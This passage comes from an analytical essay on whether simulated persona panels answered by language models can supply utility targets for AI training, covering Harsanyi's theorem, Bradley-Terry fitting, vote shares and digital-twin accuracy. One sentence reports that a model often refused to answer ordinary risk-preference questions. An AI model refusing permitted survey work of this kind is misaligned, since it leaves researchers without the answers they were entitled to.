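Personas take on different attitudes to risk when the prompt states them. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) describes a test of eight persona descriptions, from risk-averse to risk-seeking, with 50 simulated agents each. A fitted risk parameter closely followed the intended order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gambled as a rich, a middle-income and a poor persona. The prompts told the rich persona to avoid unnecessary risk and the poor one to take calculated risks. GPT-4.1 labelled its strategy "risk-seeking"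 in 85% of the poor persona's rounds, and the poor persona's sessions were 34 times as long as the rich persona's. But a census profile gives no such instructions, so the model has to infer the person's attitude to risk.

The wording of the persona may also matter. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compares nine common ways of describing the same kind of person, including "You are a Hispanic woman" and the name "Ms. Garcia", and cites earlier evidence that results can vary significantly with the wording. The rewording tests on models answering as themselves don't cover this, because they changed only the question. If a persona's utilities change when the prompt gives her a name, a developer has two utility functions for one person, and each could satisfy all the axioms.

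### Testing one persona

Suppose a persona's fitted utilities are 1.0 for the library and 0.2 for the skate park. The developer adds a coin flip between the two to the list of options, has the persona compare it with the others, and fits a utility to it as well. Under expected utility, the coin flip should score

$$0.5 \times 1.0 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$$

If the lottery scores 0.45, the error is 0.15, almost a fifth of the gap between the library's score and the skate park's. The persona is treating a 50% chance of the library as if it were about 31%.

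That doesn't prove a violation of independence, because fitted utilities reflect how reliably the persona picks one option over another and may not be vNM utilities. Suppose the hall has a fitted utility of 0.5 and the persona slightly prefers it to the coin flip. This choice would be consistent with expected utility if the hall's vNM utility were 0.65. The lottery test jointly checks whether the persona obeys expected utility and whether the fitted numbers are on the right scale.

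The developer can test independence without relying on any scale:

1. Ask the persona to choose between the hall and the coin flip.
2. Ask it to choose between a 50% chance of the hall and a 50% chance of the coin flip, with no change otherwise in both cases.

A persona that prefers the hall in the first question and the coin flip in the second violates independence, no matter what utilities are assigned to the outcomes. The developer should use new outcomes like these because Allais's examples appear in many textbooks, and a model might repeat people's well-known answers to them.

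One pair of answers isn't enough to detect an Allais pattern. If a persona prefers the hall in both questions but gives its preferred answer only 80% of the time, its two answers will disagree 32% of the time. Noise of this kind makes reversals equally likely in either direction. With an Allais pattern, the persona would choose the hall when it is certain and the coin flip when both options are long shots more often than it would make the opposite pair of choices.

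### Faithful or coherent?

If a real nurse in Ohio would make Allais's choices, which violate independence, a persona that predicts her answers perfectly will make them too, and it won't have a vNM utility. A panel that perfectly imitated people like her would therefore fail Harsanyi's first premise. A panel could satisfy the premise only by getting at least one of each person's choices wrong.

The available evidence suggests that panels built on many recent models will tend to be too coherent. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to maximise expected money even without instructions to do so, and many of the newest models in Mikaelson and colleagues' tests did much the same. If every persona on a panel maximises expected money, the panel may pass tests of the axioms but lose the differences in risk attitudes that help determine people's vNM utilities. Claude Opus 5 was an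 exception, because it was more risk-averse and its choices depended more on what was at stake. Opus 5.5 was more risk-averse still and often refused to answer.

Liu and colleagues try to restore those differences by training the model on statements that match each persona's attitude to risk. But the model itself assigned those attitudes, and it classified 94.5% of women as risk-averse. The training makes the model apply its stereotype more consistently, without necessarily making it more accurate about any particular woman.

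A defender of the theorem can reply that we should correct preferences before adding them. In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences, which they would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Savage's axioms include a version of independence, but he violated it when he first saw Allais's problem. He then decided that one of his choices was a mistake and changed it. If the nurse would do the same, it seems reasonable to count her considered preference instead of her first answer.

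This is a good reply for people who would revise their choices, but it's hard to apply to a panel. The nurse's two choices conflict under independence, but the axiom doesn't determine which one she should change. If $4,000 has a utility of 1, keeping her first choice puts the utility of $3,000 above 0.8, and keeping her second puts it below 0.8. A real nurse could decide between them, but for a persona the model has to invent the decision. Ordinary survey data can't confirm it, because surveys mostly record what people say before anyone points out a conflict. Some people also stand by both choices after hearing the argument. The mother in Machina's example, who would rather draw lots between her children, has a reason for violating independence.

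Fitting a utility function also corrects preferences, though less visibly, because it replaces conflicting answers with the closest consistent pattern. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) recommends checking that a fitted utility function predicts a model's choices well before interpreting it as the model's attitude to risk. A developer could run the same check on every persona, but dropping those that fail would leave a panel of unusually consistent personas, whose values may differ from everyone else's.

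### How far the theorem bends

Small violations of the theorem's assumptions would matter less if its conclusion still held approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves a result of this kind for the Pareto condition. Suppose that whenever everyone finds p at least as good as q, the group's utility for p is no more than ε below its utility for q. Then the group's utility function is within ε/2 of a constant plus a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with non-negative weights. The converse also holds.

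In the earlier example, the group's utilities for the library, the skate park and no change were 2, 1 and 0, so the hall's utility had to be 1.2. A developer who chose 1.5 instead would value the hall 0.3 more than a lottery that Ann and Ben each like exactly as much as the hall, so ε is 0.3. Keeping the weights of 2 and 1 and adding a constant of 0.15 gives the library 2.15, the skate park 1.15, no change 0.15 and the hall 1.35. Each differs from the developer's number by 0.15, which is ε/2.

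The theorem still assumes that the individuals and the group obey expected utility exactly. Nascimento also considers a group that has to follow unanimity only when each individual i prefers one option by at least some threshold εᵢ. With a finite list of outcomes, the group's utility is then within half of

$$a_1\varepsilon_1 + \dots + a_n\varepsilon_n$$

of a weighted sum plus a constant, where the a's are the weights.

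We can use this version for personas that only roughly obey expected utility. Suppose each persona's actual valuation of every lottery is within 0.15 of an expected-utility function. If that function ranks p above q by at least 0.3, the persona can't actually prefer q. A group that obeys expected utility and follows the personas wherever they actually agree therefore meets the weaker condition with thresholds of 0.3. If the weights add up to 1, the group's utility is within 0.15 of a weighted sum. The guarantee gets weaker as the weights grow, and they may have to be large on a divided panel, where few options are better for everyone by at least 0.3. The bound may then be too loose to tell us much.

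Nascimento also cites a 2020 result by David McCarthy and colleagues for groups that violate both independence and the Pareto condition. If such a group's preferences are smooth enough, they can still resemble a weighted sum when the options differ only slightly.

The theorem is more fragile when the odds are unknown. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) cites earlier work showing that aggregation can fail even among people with the same beliefs if they care whether odds are known. Most of the models Tak and colleagues tested nearly always preferred to bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls over an urn with an unknown mix. If personas share this tendency, a developer has another reason to state the odds in each question.

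Incomplete preferences are much less of a problem for the theorem. Danan and colleagues keep independence and represent each individual by a set of utility functions. The individual prefers one option to another only when all the functions in the set agree. Suppose Ann prefers the hall to a 30% chance of the library, and a 60% chance of the library to the hall, but has no settled view about the odds in between. If her utility is 1 for the library and 0 for no change, her utility for the hall can be any number from 0.3 to 0.6.

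If the group finds p at least as good as q whenever every individual does, then, under a technical condition, each of the group's utility functions is a weighted sum of one function from each individual's set, plus a constant, with non-negative weights. Under Pareto indifference alone, the sum can include two functions from the same person, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight.

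If Ben's utility for the hall is 0.4 and both weights are 1, the hall's total lies between 0.7 and 1.0. A lottery with a 45% chance of the library, a 45% chance of the skate park and a 10% chance of no change has a total of 0.9. This falls within the hall's range, so the group may leave the lottery unranked against the hall.

The theorem also allows the group to have complete preferences when its members don't, but then somebody has to choose a number for Ann. Harsanyi's premises permit both 0.45, which puts the lottery ahead of the hall, and 0.55, which puts the hall ahead. With forced choices, the number gets chosen without anyone noticing. If Ann answers "A" whichever option is listed first, at every probability from 30% to 60%, her averaged answers are ties and the fitted utility falls somewhere in the middle of that range.

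Danan and colleagues note that their theorem also covers people whose preferences are complete but only partly known. A developer could keep every utility function consistent with a persona's answers and rank two options only when all the resulting sums agree. If a panel has answered a few hundred questions about 373 outcomes, this target might leave a large share of pairs unranked.

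## Are the averaged numbers the utilities that the theorem adds up?

A persona that satisfies all four axioms has a vNM utility, but the developer still has to measure it. The utilities that developers usually fit depend on how consistently the persona chooses, whereas the vNM utilities in Harsanyi's theorem depend on which gambles it accepts.

### How a model turns choices into numbers

The most common model for this purpose is Bradley-Terry. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, write it with a parameter β for how closely choices follow utility. A persona with utility function u chooses x over y with probability

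$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x)-u(y)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality for a choice between two options. Solving for the gap in utility gives

$$\beta\,[u(x)-u(y)] = \log\frac{P(x \succ y)}{1-P(x \succ y)}$$

The right-hand side is called the log-odds. Suppose a persona, Jan, chooses the library over the skate park 88% of the time, and the skate park over no change 88% of the time. Both log-odds are about 2, so the two gaps in utility are equal. If we give the library a utility of 1 and no change a utility of 0, the skate park gets 0.5.

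The Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues use, replaces the curve σ with the cumulative normal distribution. This changes the spacing slightly. If a persona chose the library over the skate park 75% of the time and the skate park over no change 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry would put the skate park at 0.81, and a Thurstone model with equal variances would put it at 0.78. A ranking of outcomes fixes only the order of the numbers, so their spacing comes from the assumption about noise.

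The method fails without noise in the choices. If Jan always chose the library over the skate park and the skate park over no change, both log-odds would be infinite and the model would have no finite solution. This can easily happen with a language model that always gives its most likely answer. Developers can keep the utilities finite by penalizing large ones, but the penalty then helps determine the spacing between them.

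### Consistency and gambles can give different answers

Suppose Jan is indifferent between the skate park for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of the library and a 20% chance of no change. Her vNM utility for the skate park is therefore 0.8, but her fitted utility is 0.5. A second persona, Kit, likes no change best and the library least. Kit's vNM and fitted utilities happen to be the same.

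| Outcome | Jan, from choices | Jan, from gambles | Kit, from either | Mean, from choices | Mean, from gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: library | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y: skate park | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| o: no change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The mean of the fitted utilities ranks the skate park last, and the mean of the vNM utilities ranks it first.

Different weights can't repair the first target. Suppose a lottery offers a 70% chance of the library and a 30% chance of no change. Jan's expected vNM utility is 0.7 from the lottery and 0.8 from the skate park. Kit's is 0.3 from the lottery and 0.35 from the skate park, so both prefer the skate park. But the target built from fitted utilities gives the lottery 0.5 and the skate park 0.425, which ranks the lottery higher. By Harsanyi's theorem, no weighted sum of the personas' vNM utilities with positive weights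 could contradict their unanimous preference in this way. A developer can therefore average the numbers with equal weights and still violate the premise that was supposed to justify averaging.

The two scales can diverge because some comparisons are easy even when little is at stake. Almost anyone will choose $101 over $100 every time, so a Bradley-Terry model would put an enormous gap between their utilities. Choosing between a kayak and a horse is harder, so a persona might split its answers evenly even if it would pay a lot to avoid getting the wrong one.

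There is also a respectable theory of random choice in which choice rates don't depend on the size of the utility gap between options. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey, 2024) uses this theory, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's random expected utility model. Each time a person chooses, they act on a vNM utility function drawn at random from their own distribution. The rate at which they choose x over y is the probability of drawing a function that ranks x higher, whether by a little or a lot. Someone who always prefers x slightly and someone who always prefers it strongly both choose it 100% of the time.

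Fitted utilities do equal the persona's vNM utilities, up to the choice of zero and unit, if its choices between lotteries also follow the Bradley-Terry formula with expected utilities in it. This assumes something about how the persona handles risk, and a developer who has asked only about guaranteed outcomes has no evidence for it. Aouad and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their summary of Harsanyi's theorem that their utilities are defined over deterministic outcomes, whereas the theorem's are defined over lotteries.

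The mismatch matters in training. In the standard procedure, as they describe it, the developer looks for a policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\bar u(x)\big] - \gamma\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\text{ref}})$$

Here ū is the mean utility, and the second term penalizes moving away from the original model. A policy assigns a probability to every possible reply, so it is a lottery, and the first term is its expected utility. Training therefore treats the fitted utilities as vNM utilities. With the choice-based numbers for Jan and Kit and a negligible penalty, a model that proposed the library 70% of the time and no change the other 30% would count as optimal, although both personas would rather it proposed the skate park.

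A developer can avoid the problem by asking about gambles. To place the skate park on Jan's scale, the developer asks whether she prefers it to a gamble with a 50% chance of the library and a 50% chance of no change, then raises or lowers the odds depending on her answer. Five such questions narrow the probability at which she switches to a range of about three percentage points. For a list of 373 outcomes, with the best and worst already known, this takes 371 × 5 = 1,855 questions per persona, or 371,000 for a panel of 200, compared with about 76,000 votes in the simulated citizen assembly. That number is manageable with simulated respondents, although noisy answers would increase it. The answers would still leave the unit of each persona's utility undetermined.

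### Whose utilities are larger?

Choices between outcomes without risk reveal only the product of β and the gap in utility. A persona with twice the utilities and half the β would give the same answers at the same rates. Developers usually set β to 1 for everyone, so each persona's utilities are measured relative to the noise in its own answers. The personas that answer most consistently then get the largest utilities and the most influence on the mean.

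For example, Aouad and colleagues built "digital twins", personas based on real people's survey answers, and asked them which of two chatbot replies to a user with a mean boss would be more helpful. One twin chose the first reply with 85% probability, which gives log-odds of 1.75. Another chose each reply with 50% probability, which gives log-odds of 0. If these two were the whole panel, the first twin would decide the result.

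The probabilities come from a single pass of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was given a summary of the person's survey answers. The first twin may care more about the difference, but the 85% may measure how confidently the model can predict this person's choice rather than how steadily the person would choose. Someone whose survey answers give little information about their views on chatbots would then get small utilities and have little influence on the target, even if they felt strongly.

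Economists have a similar problem with consumers. They often estimate a distribution of utilities from purchases, using discrete-choice models like Bradley-Terry, and judge a policy by the average utility. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey conclude that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fully support this practice. The theorem doesn't connect the weights to people's shares of the population, and choices don't supply the common scale that equal weights need.

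They illustrate this with two groups of equal size who choose between a and b, where b has a utility of 0 for everyone. In the first group, 90% give a a utility of 1 and the rest give it −1. In the second, 30% give it 1 and 70% give it −1. The mean utility of a is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3-0.7) = 0.2$$

so a wins. If people in the second group feel three times as strongly, their utilities are 3 and −3, the mean is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and b wins. Everybody makes the same choices in both cases. A planner can impose a scale, for example by making everyone's utilities run from −1 to 1, but Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey deny that the planner can then claim to maximise average utility in any meaningful sense.

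In a Bradley-Terry model, more consistent choices indicate stronger feelings only if everyone has the same β, and the choices themselves can't establish that.

### Vote shares are a third quantity

Vote shares don't measure how strongly each persona prefers one option to another, even if the personas have vNM utilities on a common scale. If four of six personas prefer x to y by 0.1 and the other two prefer y to x by 0.9, x gets 67% of the votes but y has the higher mean utility.

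The citizen assembly drew new personas for each question, so its data don't contain a full preference order for any persona. A developer therefore has no individual utility functions to average, whether fitted or vNM, and could only pool the votes and fit one function to all of them, as standard training on human feedback does. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's answers.

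This mythical user need not have the panel's mean utilities, or even agree with its majorities. Gölz and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda score, the share of comparisons that an option wins. Suppose 60% of personas rank the library first, the skate park second and no change last, while 40% rank the skate park first, no change second and the library last. If the developer asks only about the library and the skate park, the library wins with 60%. If the developer asks about all three pairs equally often, the library still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the skate park wins 70%, the average of 40% against the library and 100% against no change. Adding the questions about no change makes the fit rank the skate park above the library, even though most personas prefer the library.

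The difference between means and majorities can also be large in practice. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey reanalysed the limits on Japanese car exports to the United States in the 1980s. For each consumer, they estimated the compensating variation, the amount of money that would make up for the higher prices. Among consumers reasonably likely to buy a car, the average loss was about $319, but the median was zero to the nearest dollar, apparently because a few people lost a lot.

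### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues ask how to recover a population's mean utility when each person answers only a few questions, as human raters do. They first show that the usual pooled fit can rank options in the wrong order. In one version of their example, 70% of users prefer option A to option B by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 10, so A's mean utility is 2.3 units lower than B's. But the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so A gets 0.7 × 0.73, or about 51%, of all choices, and the pooled fit ranks A slightly above B. The fit would hardly change if the minority's preference grew from 10 units to 1,000.

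They also work out what the pooled fit recovers instead. They assume that a person's utility for a reply is a weighted sum of the reply's features, and let the vector bᵢ contain person i's weights. If the differences in features between paired replies follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit points in the direction of

$$\sum_i w_i\, b_i, \qquad w_i = \text{average over questions of } P_i(1-P_i)$$

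where Pᵢ is the probability that person i chooses the first reply. The product P(1 − P) is 0.25 for someone who is evenly split and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure. The fit therefore reduces the influence of people with strong preferences.

Aouad and colleagues regard this as a bias, but Harsanyi's premises don't exclude it. All the weights are positive, so if the fitted utilities were vNM utilities, the pooled fit would satisfy strong Pareto just as the mean does. An argument against the pooled fit therefore has to appeal to equal weighting or object, as Sen did to Harsanyi, that the weights change with people's utilities.

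The sign estimator replaces the usual loss function. It looks for the utility function whose ranking agrees with as many individual choices as possible, which means maximising the average of

$$(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(u(x_1)-u(x_2)\big)$$

where Y is 1 if the person chose x₁ and 0 if they chose x₂. An answer counts for or against a ranking by the same amount, however large the gap in fitted utility. The ideal solution follows the majority on every pair if one utility function can do so.

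Aouad and colleagues connect majorities to the mean by assuming that individual utilities are distributed symmetrically around their average. Let t be the mean gap in utility between x₁ and x₂, and let ε be the deviation of a person's own gap from t. The share choosing x₁ is the average of σ(t + ε). If ε and −ε are equally likely, this share is one half when t = 0, and it rises with t. A majority therefore chooses x₁ exactly when x₁ has the higher mean utility. Economists often model tastes with a normal distribution, which satisfies this assumption.

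The symmetry assumption excludes the cases in which votes and means conflict. Preferences aren't symmetrical in the panel of four mild personas and two strong ones, or among the users in the 70–30 example. In the 70–30 example, the sign estimator also ranks A above B, because A has 51% of the choices. It doesn't detect a minority with strong preferences, because it relies on the assumption that equally strong preferences on the other side balance them.

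For their main experiment, Aouad and colleagues took 200 digital twins from a collection of about 2,500, each based on a real person's answers to around 500 questions. They chose half by clustering the survey answers, to cover a wide range of people, and half at random. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with each twin's survey summary, gave the twin's probability of preferring the first reply for 43,834 pairs of chatbot replies. The replies came from data that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants.

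They then fitted a vector of 2,880 feature weights to each twin's probabilities and averaged the 200 vectors. This average was the benchmark. Next, they simulated choices by twins drawn at random and gave both estimators the choices without saying which twin had made them. These are the results for about 200,000 simulated choices:

| | Pooled fit | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the benchmark | 63° | 41° |
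| Pairs ranked differently from the benchmark | about 12% | 8% |
| Angle, with 12 times the variance between twins | 74° | 50° |
| Pairs ranked differently, with 12 times the variance | 18% | 11% |

An angle of 0° means that the estimate has the right direction, and 90° means that it is unrelated to the benchmark. The sign estimator is clearly better, and it can tolerate some violations of the assumption, since the twins' utilities aren't symmetrical. It also did better than a method that uses who gave which answers to sort people into two, three or five groups. Still, 41° is a large error. If the feature differences were spread evenly in all directions, an error of that size would reverse 41/180, or 23%, of rankings. Only 8% were actually reversed, which suggests that many of the errors are in features that seldom matter for these pairs.

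The simulation generates its choices from the fitted utilities using Bradley-Terry, so it can't show what happens when that model is wrong. The benchmark is the mean of utilities fitted to GPT-4o-mini's answers, and the study didn't collect the 200 people's own choices between the replies. An estimator could therefore match the benchmark perfectly and still be wrong about those people's utilities.

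For general utility functions, the sign estimator recovers only the order of the mean utilities. Aouad and colleagues note that two utility functions with the same order can produce different trained models when training penalizes departures from the original model. A target that has to evaluate lotteries must also capture how far apart the mean utilities are.

A developer with a persona panel has little need for the estimator. Aouad and colleagues computed their benchmark by asking every twin every question, fitting each twin's utilities and taking the mean. The developer can get a mean-utility target the same way. The estimator is more useful with human raters, who can't answer 43,834 questions each.

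### How much average utility can votes lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio they call distortion. They divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy that a training method produces, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half of the highest possible average. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β.

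If each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options, even with unlimited data. If people choose the worst possible option over the best one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is about 2.34.

Suppose about 19% of the personas assign a utility of 1 to option a and 0 to every other option. The remaining 81% assign 0 to option a and 0.1 to every other option. With β at 4.6, the minority chooses option a over any other option 99% of the time and the majority does so 39% of the time, so the combined vote is evenly split. Votes between any two of the other options are also evenly split. Nobody could therefore tell from the votes which option is a, even though its mean utility is 0.19 and every other option's is about 0.08.

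The formula also implies that votes from more consistent personas can be less informative about the mean. As β approaches 0, choice rates become almost proportional to gaps in utility, and the bound falls to 1. When β is large, slight and strong preferences both produce nearly unanimous answers, and at β = 10 the bound is 5. Recent language models choose more consistently, which would make this problem worse.

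Training methods differ in how close they come to the bound.

| Method | Free to depart from the original model | Required to stay close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward fitting | At least about β, at most of order β² | Grows exponentially with β, or has no limit |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Lowest possible guarantee with one answer per person | About β/2 | About β/2 |

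These approximations are for large β. Nash learning looks for a policy whose replies win at least half the votes, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. Its guarantee matches the lower bound exactly, so its distortion is at most 2.34 in the example above. For pooled fitting without the closeness requirement, the proven upper limit on distortion is the square of that bound, about 5.5.

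Pooled fitting does so much worse under the requirement because its comparisons may mostly involve replies that the model hardly ever gives. Suppose nearly all the comparisons set a or b against c, a reply most people love. A tiny minority loves b, and everyone else finds a slightly better than b. The fit can then rank b above a, because the minority's votes for b over c outnumber the votes that a wins against c. This does no harm if the model can give c. But if the original model almost never gave c, the trained model is left with a and b, and it favors b, which almost nobody values.

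The lower bound applies to the citizen assembly because it collected one vote from each persona. A developer who questioned each persona repeatedly could avoid the bound, because Bradley-Terry would then recover every persona's utilities up to a constant, and the developer could average them. But the developer must be willing to choose an option that loses a majority vote against every alternative, because Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still holds for any method that rarely chooses such options, even with several answers per person.

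The bounds describe worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical panel loses. They also depend on more information than vNM utilities contain, because a ratio of averages changes with the zero point. If everyone's utilities in the coin-toss example ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the ratio would fall from 2.3 to about 1.1, although the preferences would be the same. The results are good evidence that votes can hide large differences in mean utility on an agreed scale, but they don't show which scale a developer should choose.

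### Averaging choices instead of utilities

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey conclude that a planner who can't compare strengths of preference should average people's choices. In their example, 90% of one group and 30% of another choose option a, so a planner who weights the groups equally should choose it with 60% probability. Rescaling anyone's utilities doesn't change this result. The rule is equivalent to picking a person at random and doing what that person would choose.

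They derive it from a different unanimity condition on choice probabilities. For instance, if everyone chooses b at least 10% of the time, the planner must too. The same goes for any other linear statement about the probabilities of choosing from a given set of options. They prove that a planner who obeys expected utility, possibly with a random utility function, satisfies this condition exactly when the planner's random utility is a weighted average of the individuals'. In the example, a planner who maximises average utility violates the condition by always choosing a, although both groups choose b at least 10% of the time.

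This result fits the citizen assembly better than Harsanyi's theorem does, because Mazeika and colleagues train their model to choose A as often as the personas do, which is an equal-weighted average of choices. A developer could start from this result to defend vote shares formally, without needing a common unit of utility. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey add that if every group has positive weight, the rule always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the highest possible total utility, whereas averaging utilities on a mistaken scale can do arbitrarily badly.

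But averaging choices can break Harsanyi's version of unanimity. Suppose the library gives Ann a utility of 1 and Ben 0, the skate park gives Ann 0 and Ben 1, and a large community hall gives each of them 0.9. If the town picks Ann or Ben at random to choose among the three, it builds the library half the time and the skate park half the time, so each has an expected utility of 0.5. Both would prefer the hall, but the town never builds it because each would choose their own favourite.

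## Does agreement among personas carry the authority of agreement among people?

When the town never builds the large hall, Ann and Ben both have a complaint, and the town can't tell either of them that it refuses the hall for the other's sake. The usual reason for thinking that unanimity should bind a group is that overriding it harms people or disrespects what they want, without benefiting anyone. Pareto indifference has a similar basis, since nobody can complain about which option the group chooses if everyone is indifferent between them.

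Even among people, the unanimity principle has limits. An agreement may rest on opposed beliefs, and Harsanyi would have ignored a unanimous wish that came from sadism or envy. Where unanimity does bind, the reason is that overriding it wrongs somebody. If a target goes against 200 personas who all agree, we need to know whom, if anyone, it wrongs.

### Are personas parties or estimates?

Overriding the personas' agreement might wrong them if each is a party with its own claims, but a simulated nurse who votes against a carbon tax will never pay it. She consists of a prompt and a short run of a language model, and in Mazeika and colleagues' pipeline the run ends after one vote. Whether language models have interests is an open question. If they do, the interests presumably belong to the model that answers as all 200 personas, and that model is unlikely to have an interest in a nurse's tax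 bill. If each persona did have claims, a developer could also create 1,000 claimants by running the nurse's prompt 1,000 times.

It is more plausible to treat each persona as an estimate of what a real person prefers. The complaint then belongs to the real nurse, and Harsanyi's premises apply to her and everyone else in the population. Real people's preferences must obey expected utility theory, and the target must respect real people's unanimity. The panel is like an opinion poll. Agreement among 200 personas is evidence that people agree, and the developer should give it only as much weight as the panel's accuracy warrants.

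Mazeika and colleagues say that real census profiles ensure their assembly is demographically representative of the United States. This is useful, but a panel with the right number of nurses from Ohio could still be wrong about what every one of those nurses thinks.

### What averaging does to error

Suppose a developer wants to know how much better a carbon tax is than no tax, on some agreed scale. Let dᵢ be the true gap in utility for person i. The persona reports

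$$\hat d_i = d_i + b + e_i$$

where b is an error that all the personas share and eᵢ is an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over n personas reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to 1/√n, which is about 0.07 for 200 personas. It does nothing to b. If b is 0.3, it is still 0.3 in the mean.

If the true mean gap is −0.2, people are better off without the tax on average, but the panel's mean will be close to +0.1. A panel of 20 personas would rank the two options wrongly about 67% of the time. With 200 personas the figure is 92%, and with 2,000 the panel would almost never get the answer right. Adding personas makes the wrong answer more dependable. (A bias that raised every outcome by the same amount would be harmless.)

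Personas can share errors for several reasons. Mazeika and colleagues' simulated citizens, for example, all come from one language model and follow instructions that differ only in the profile.

Studies of digital twins provide the best measurement of such errors. In one early study, twins based on two-hour interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again. For twins built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 people who each answered more than 500 questions, the figure was 88%. But both tests used well-known surveys and experiments that might have been in the language model's training data, and the Twin-2K-500 test didn't compare the twins with simpler personas.

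Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A total of 1,784 people from Twin-2K-500 returned to take part across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article, and their twins were given the same questions. Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins predict which people give higher answers than others.

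| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The long record of answers helped only a little to tell people apart, and it barely improved accuracy over the demographic facts. Other base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

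The most important result for a mean-utility target is that the twins' mean answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the people's mean on a typical outcome. A typical study had about 700 participants, so independent errors would account for only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, and the rest is error that the twins share. Peng and colleagues estimate that about ten real people would give as accurate a mean as all of the twins.

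Some of the errors are consistently in one direction. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. They were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A developer who trained an AI model on these averages would get a model whose answers favor algorithms more than the public's do.

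### Unanimity that the population lacks

A shared error can also make a divided population look unanimous. Suppose 60% of people prefer x to y by 0.2 and the other 40% prefer y to x by 0.2. If their personas share a bias of 0.3 towards x, the first group's personas prefer x by 0.5 and the second group's prefer x by 0.1. Strong Pareto then requires the target to rank x above y whatever the weights, although with the true preferences the ranking would depend on the weights.

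This is a serious problem for large panels, because the theorem restricts their targets only where the personas agree. Shared errors create a false consensus, which independent errors would tend to break up because some personas would err towards y. A model that answers very consistently is therefore more likely to produce unanimity, and the developer may mistake its consistency for accuracy.

Near-unanimous panels of this kind do occur. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* put eight policy questions to 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and compared their answers with two national surveys. The personas were played by OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. These are the shares in favour of the first option on four of the questions:

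| Question | Full persona | Demographics only | No persona | Real survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible work for parents, or higher leave benefits? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Easier home loans, or reserved housing for young families? | 98% | 97% | 49% | 53% |
| Renewable energy technology, or recycling technology? | 12% | 76% | 100% | 51% |
| Stricter penalties for polluters, or voluntary efforts? | 43% | 38% | 18% | 54% |

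On flexible work, the model gives the same answer with or without a persona. The consensus therefore seems to come from the model, and adding more profiles wouldn't make it better evidence about Koreans. If we drew six real people at random from a population that splits 61 to 39 in favour of flexible work, all six would favour it about 5% of the time, whereas six of these personas would do so almost every time.

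The model's answers about renewable technology depend on how much the prompt says about the person. They always favour the technology when the prompt has no persona, but usually don't when it includes a full life story. The public is evenly split.

The survey respondents had ranked a longer list of options, so the questions don't match exactly. But when the personas answered the original questionnaire, the average gap was still 31 percentage points. Five other models did about as badly on the simpler version, with gaps of 23 to 31 points.

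A developer might hope that errors cancel out across different language models. The same study can help test this, because it also simulated a real 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers made 498 agents from the records of respondents to the poll's first survey, and each of six models played all of them. At the start, 57% of the real panel wanted to resume construction. The six models' figures ranged from 29% to 89% but averaged 55%.

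After deliberation, the errors no longer cancelled out. The real panel ended at 59%, while the six simulated panels averaged 41% and all had a majority for halting construction. Different models can evidently share an error too, and the good average before deliberation may have been luck, since it came from a single question.

### Personas that are too much alike

Suppose a persona's answers fall somewhere between the real person's preferences and the model's own default. If m is the default utility function, uᵢ the person's and sᵢ the share of the person that comes through, the persona's utility function is

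$$\hat u_i = (1-s_i)\,m + s_i\,u_i$$

and the panel's mean is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat u_i = (1-\bar s)\,m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i\,u_i$$

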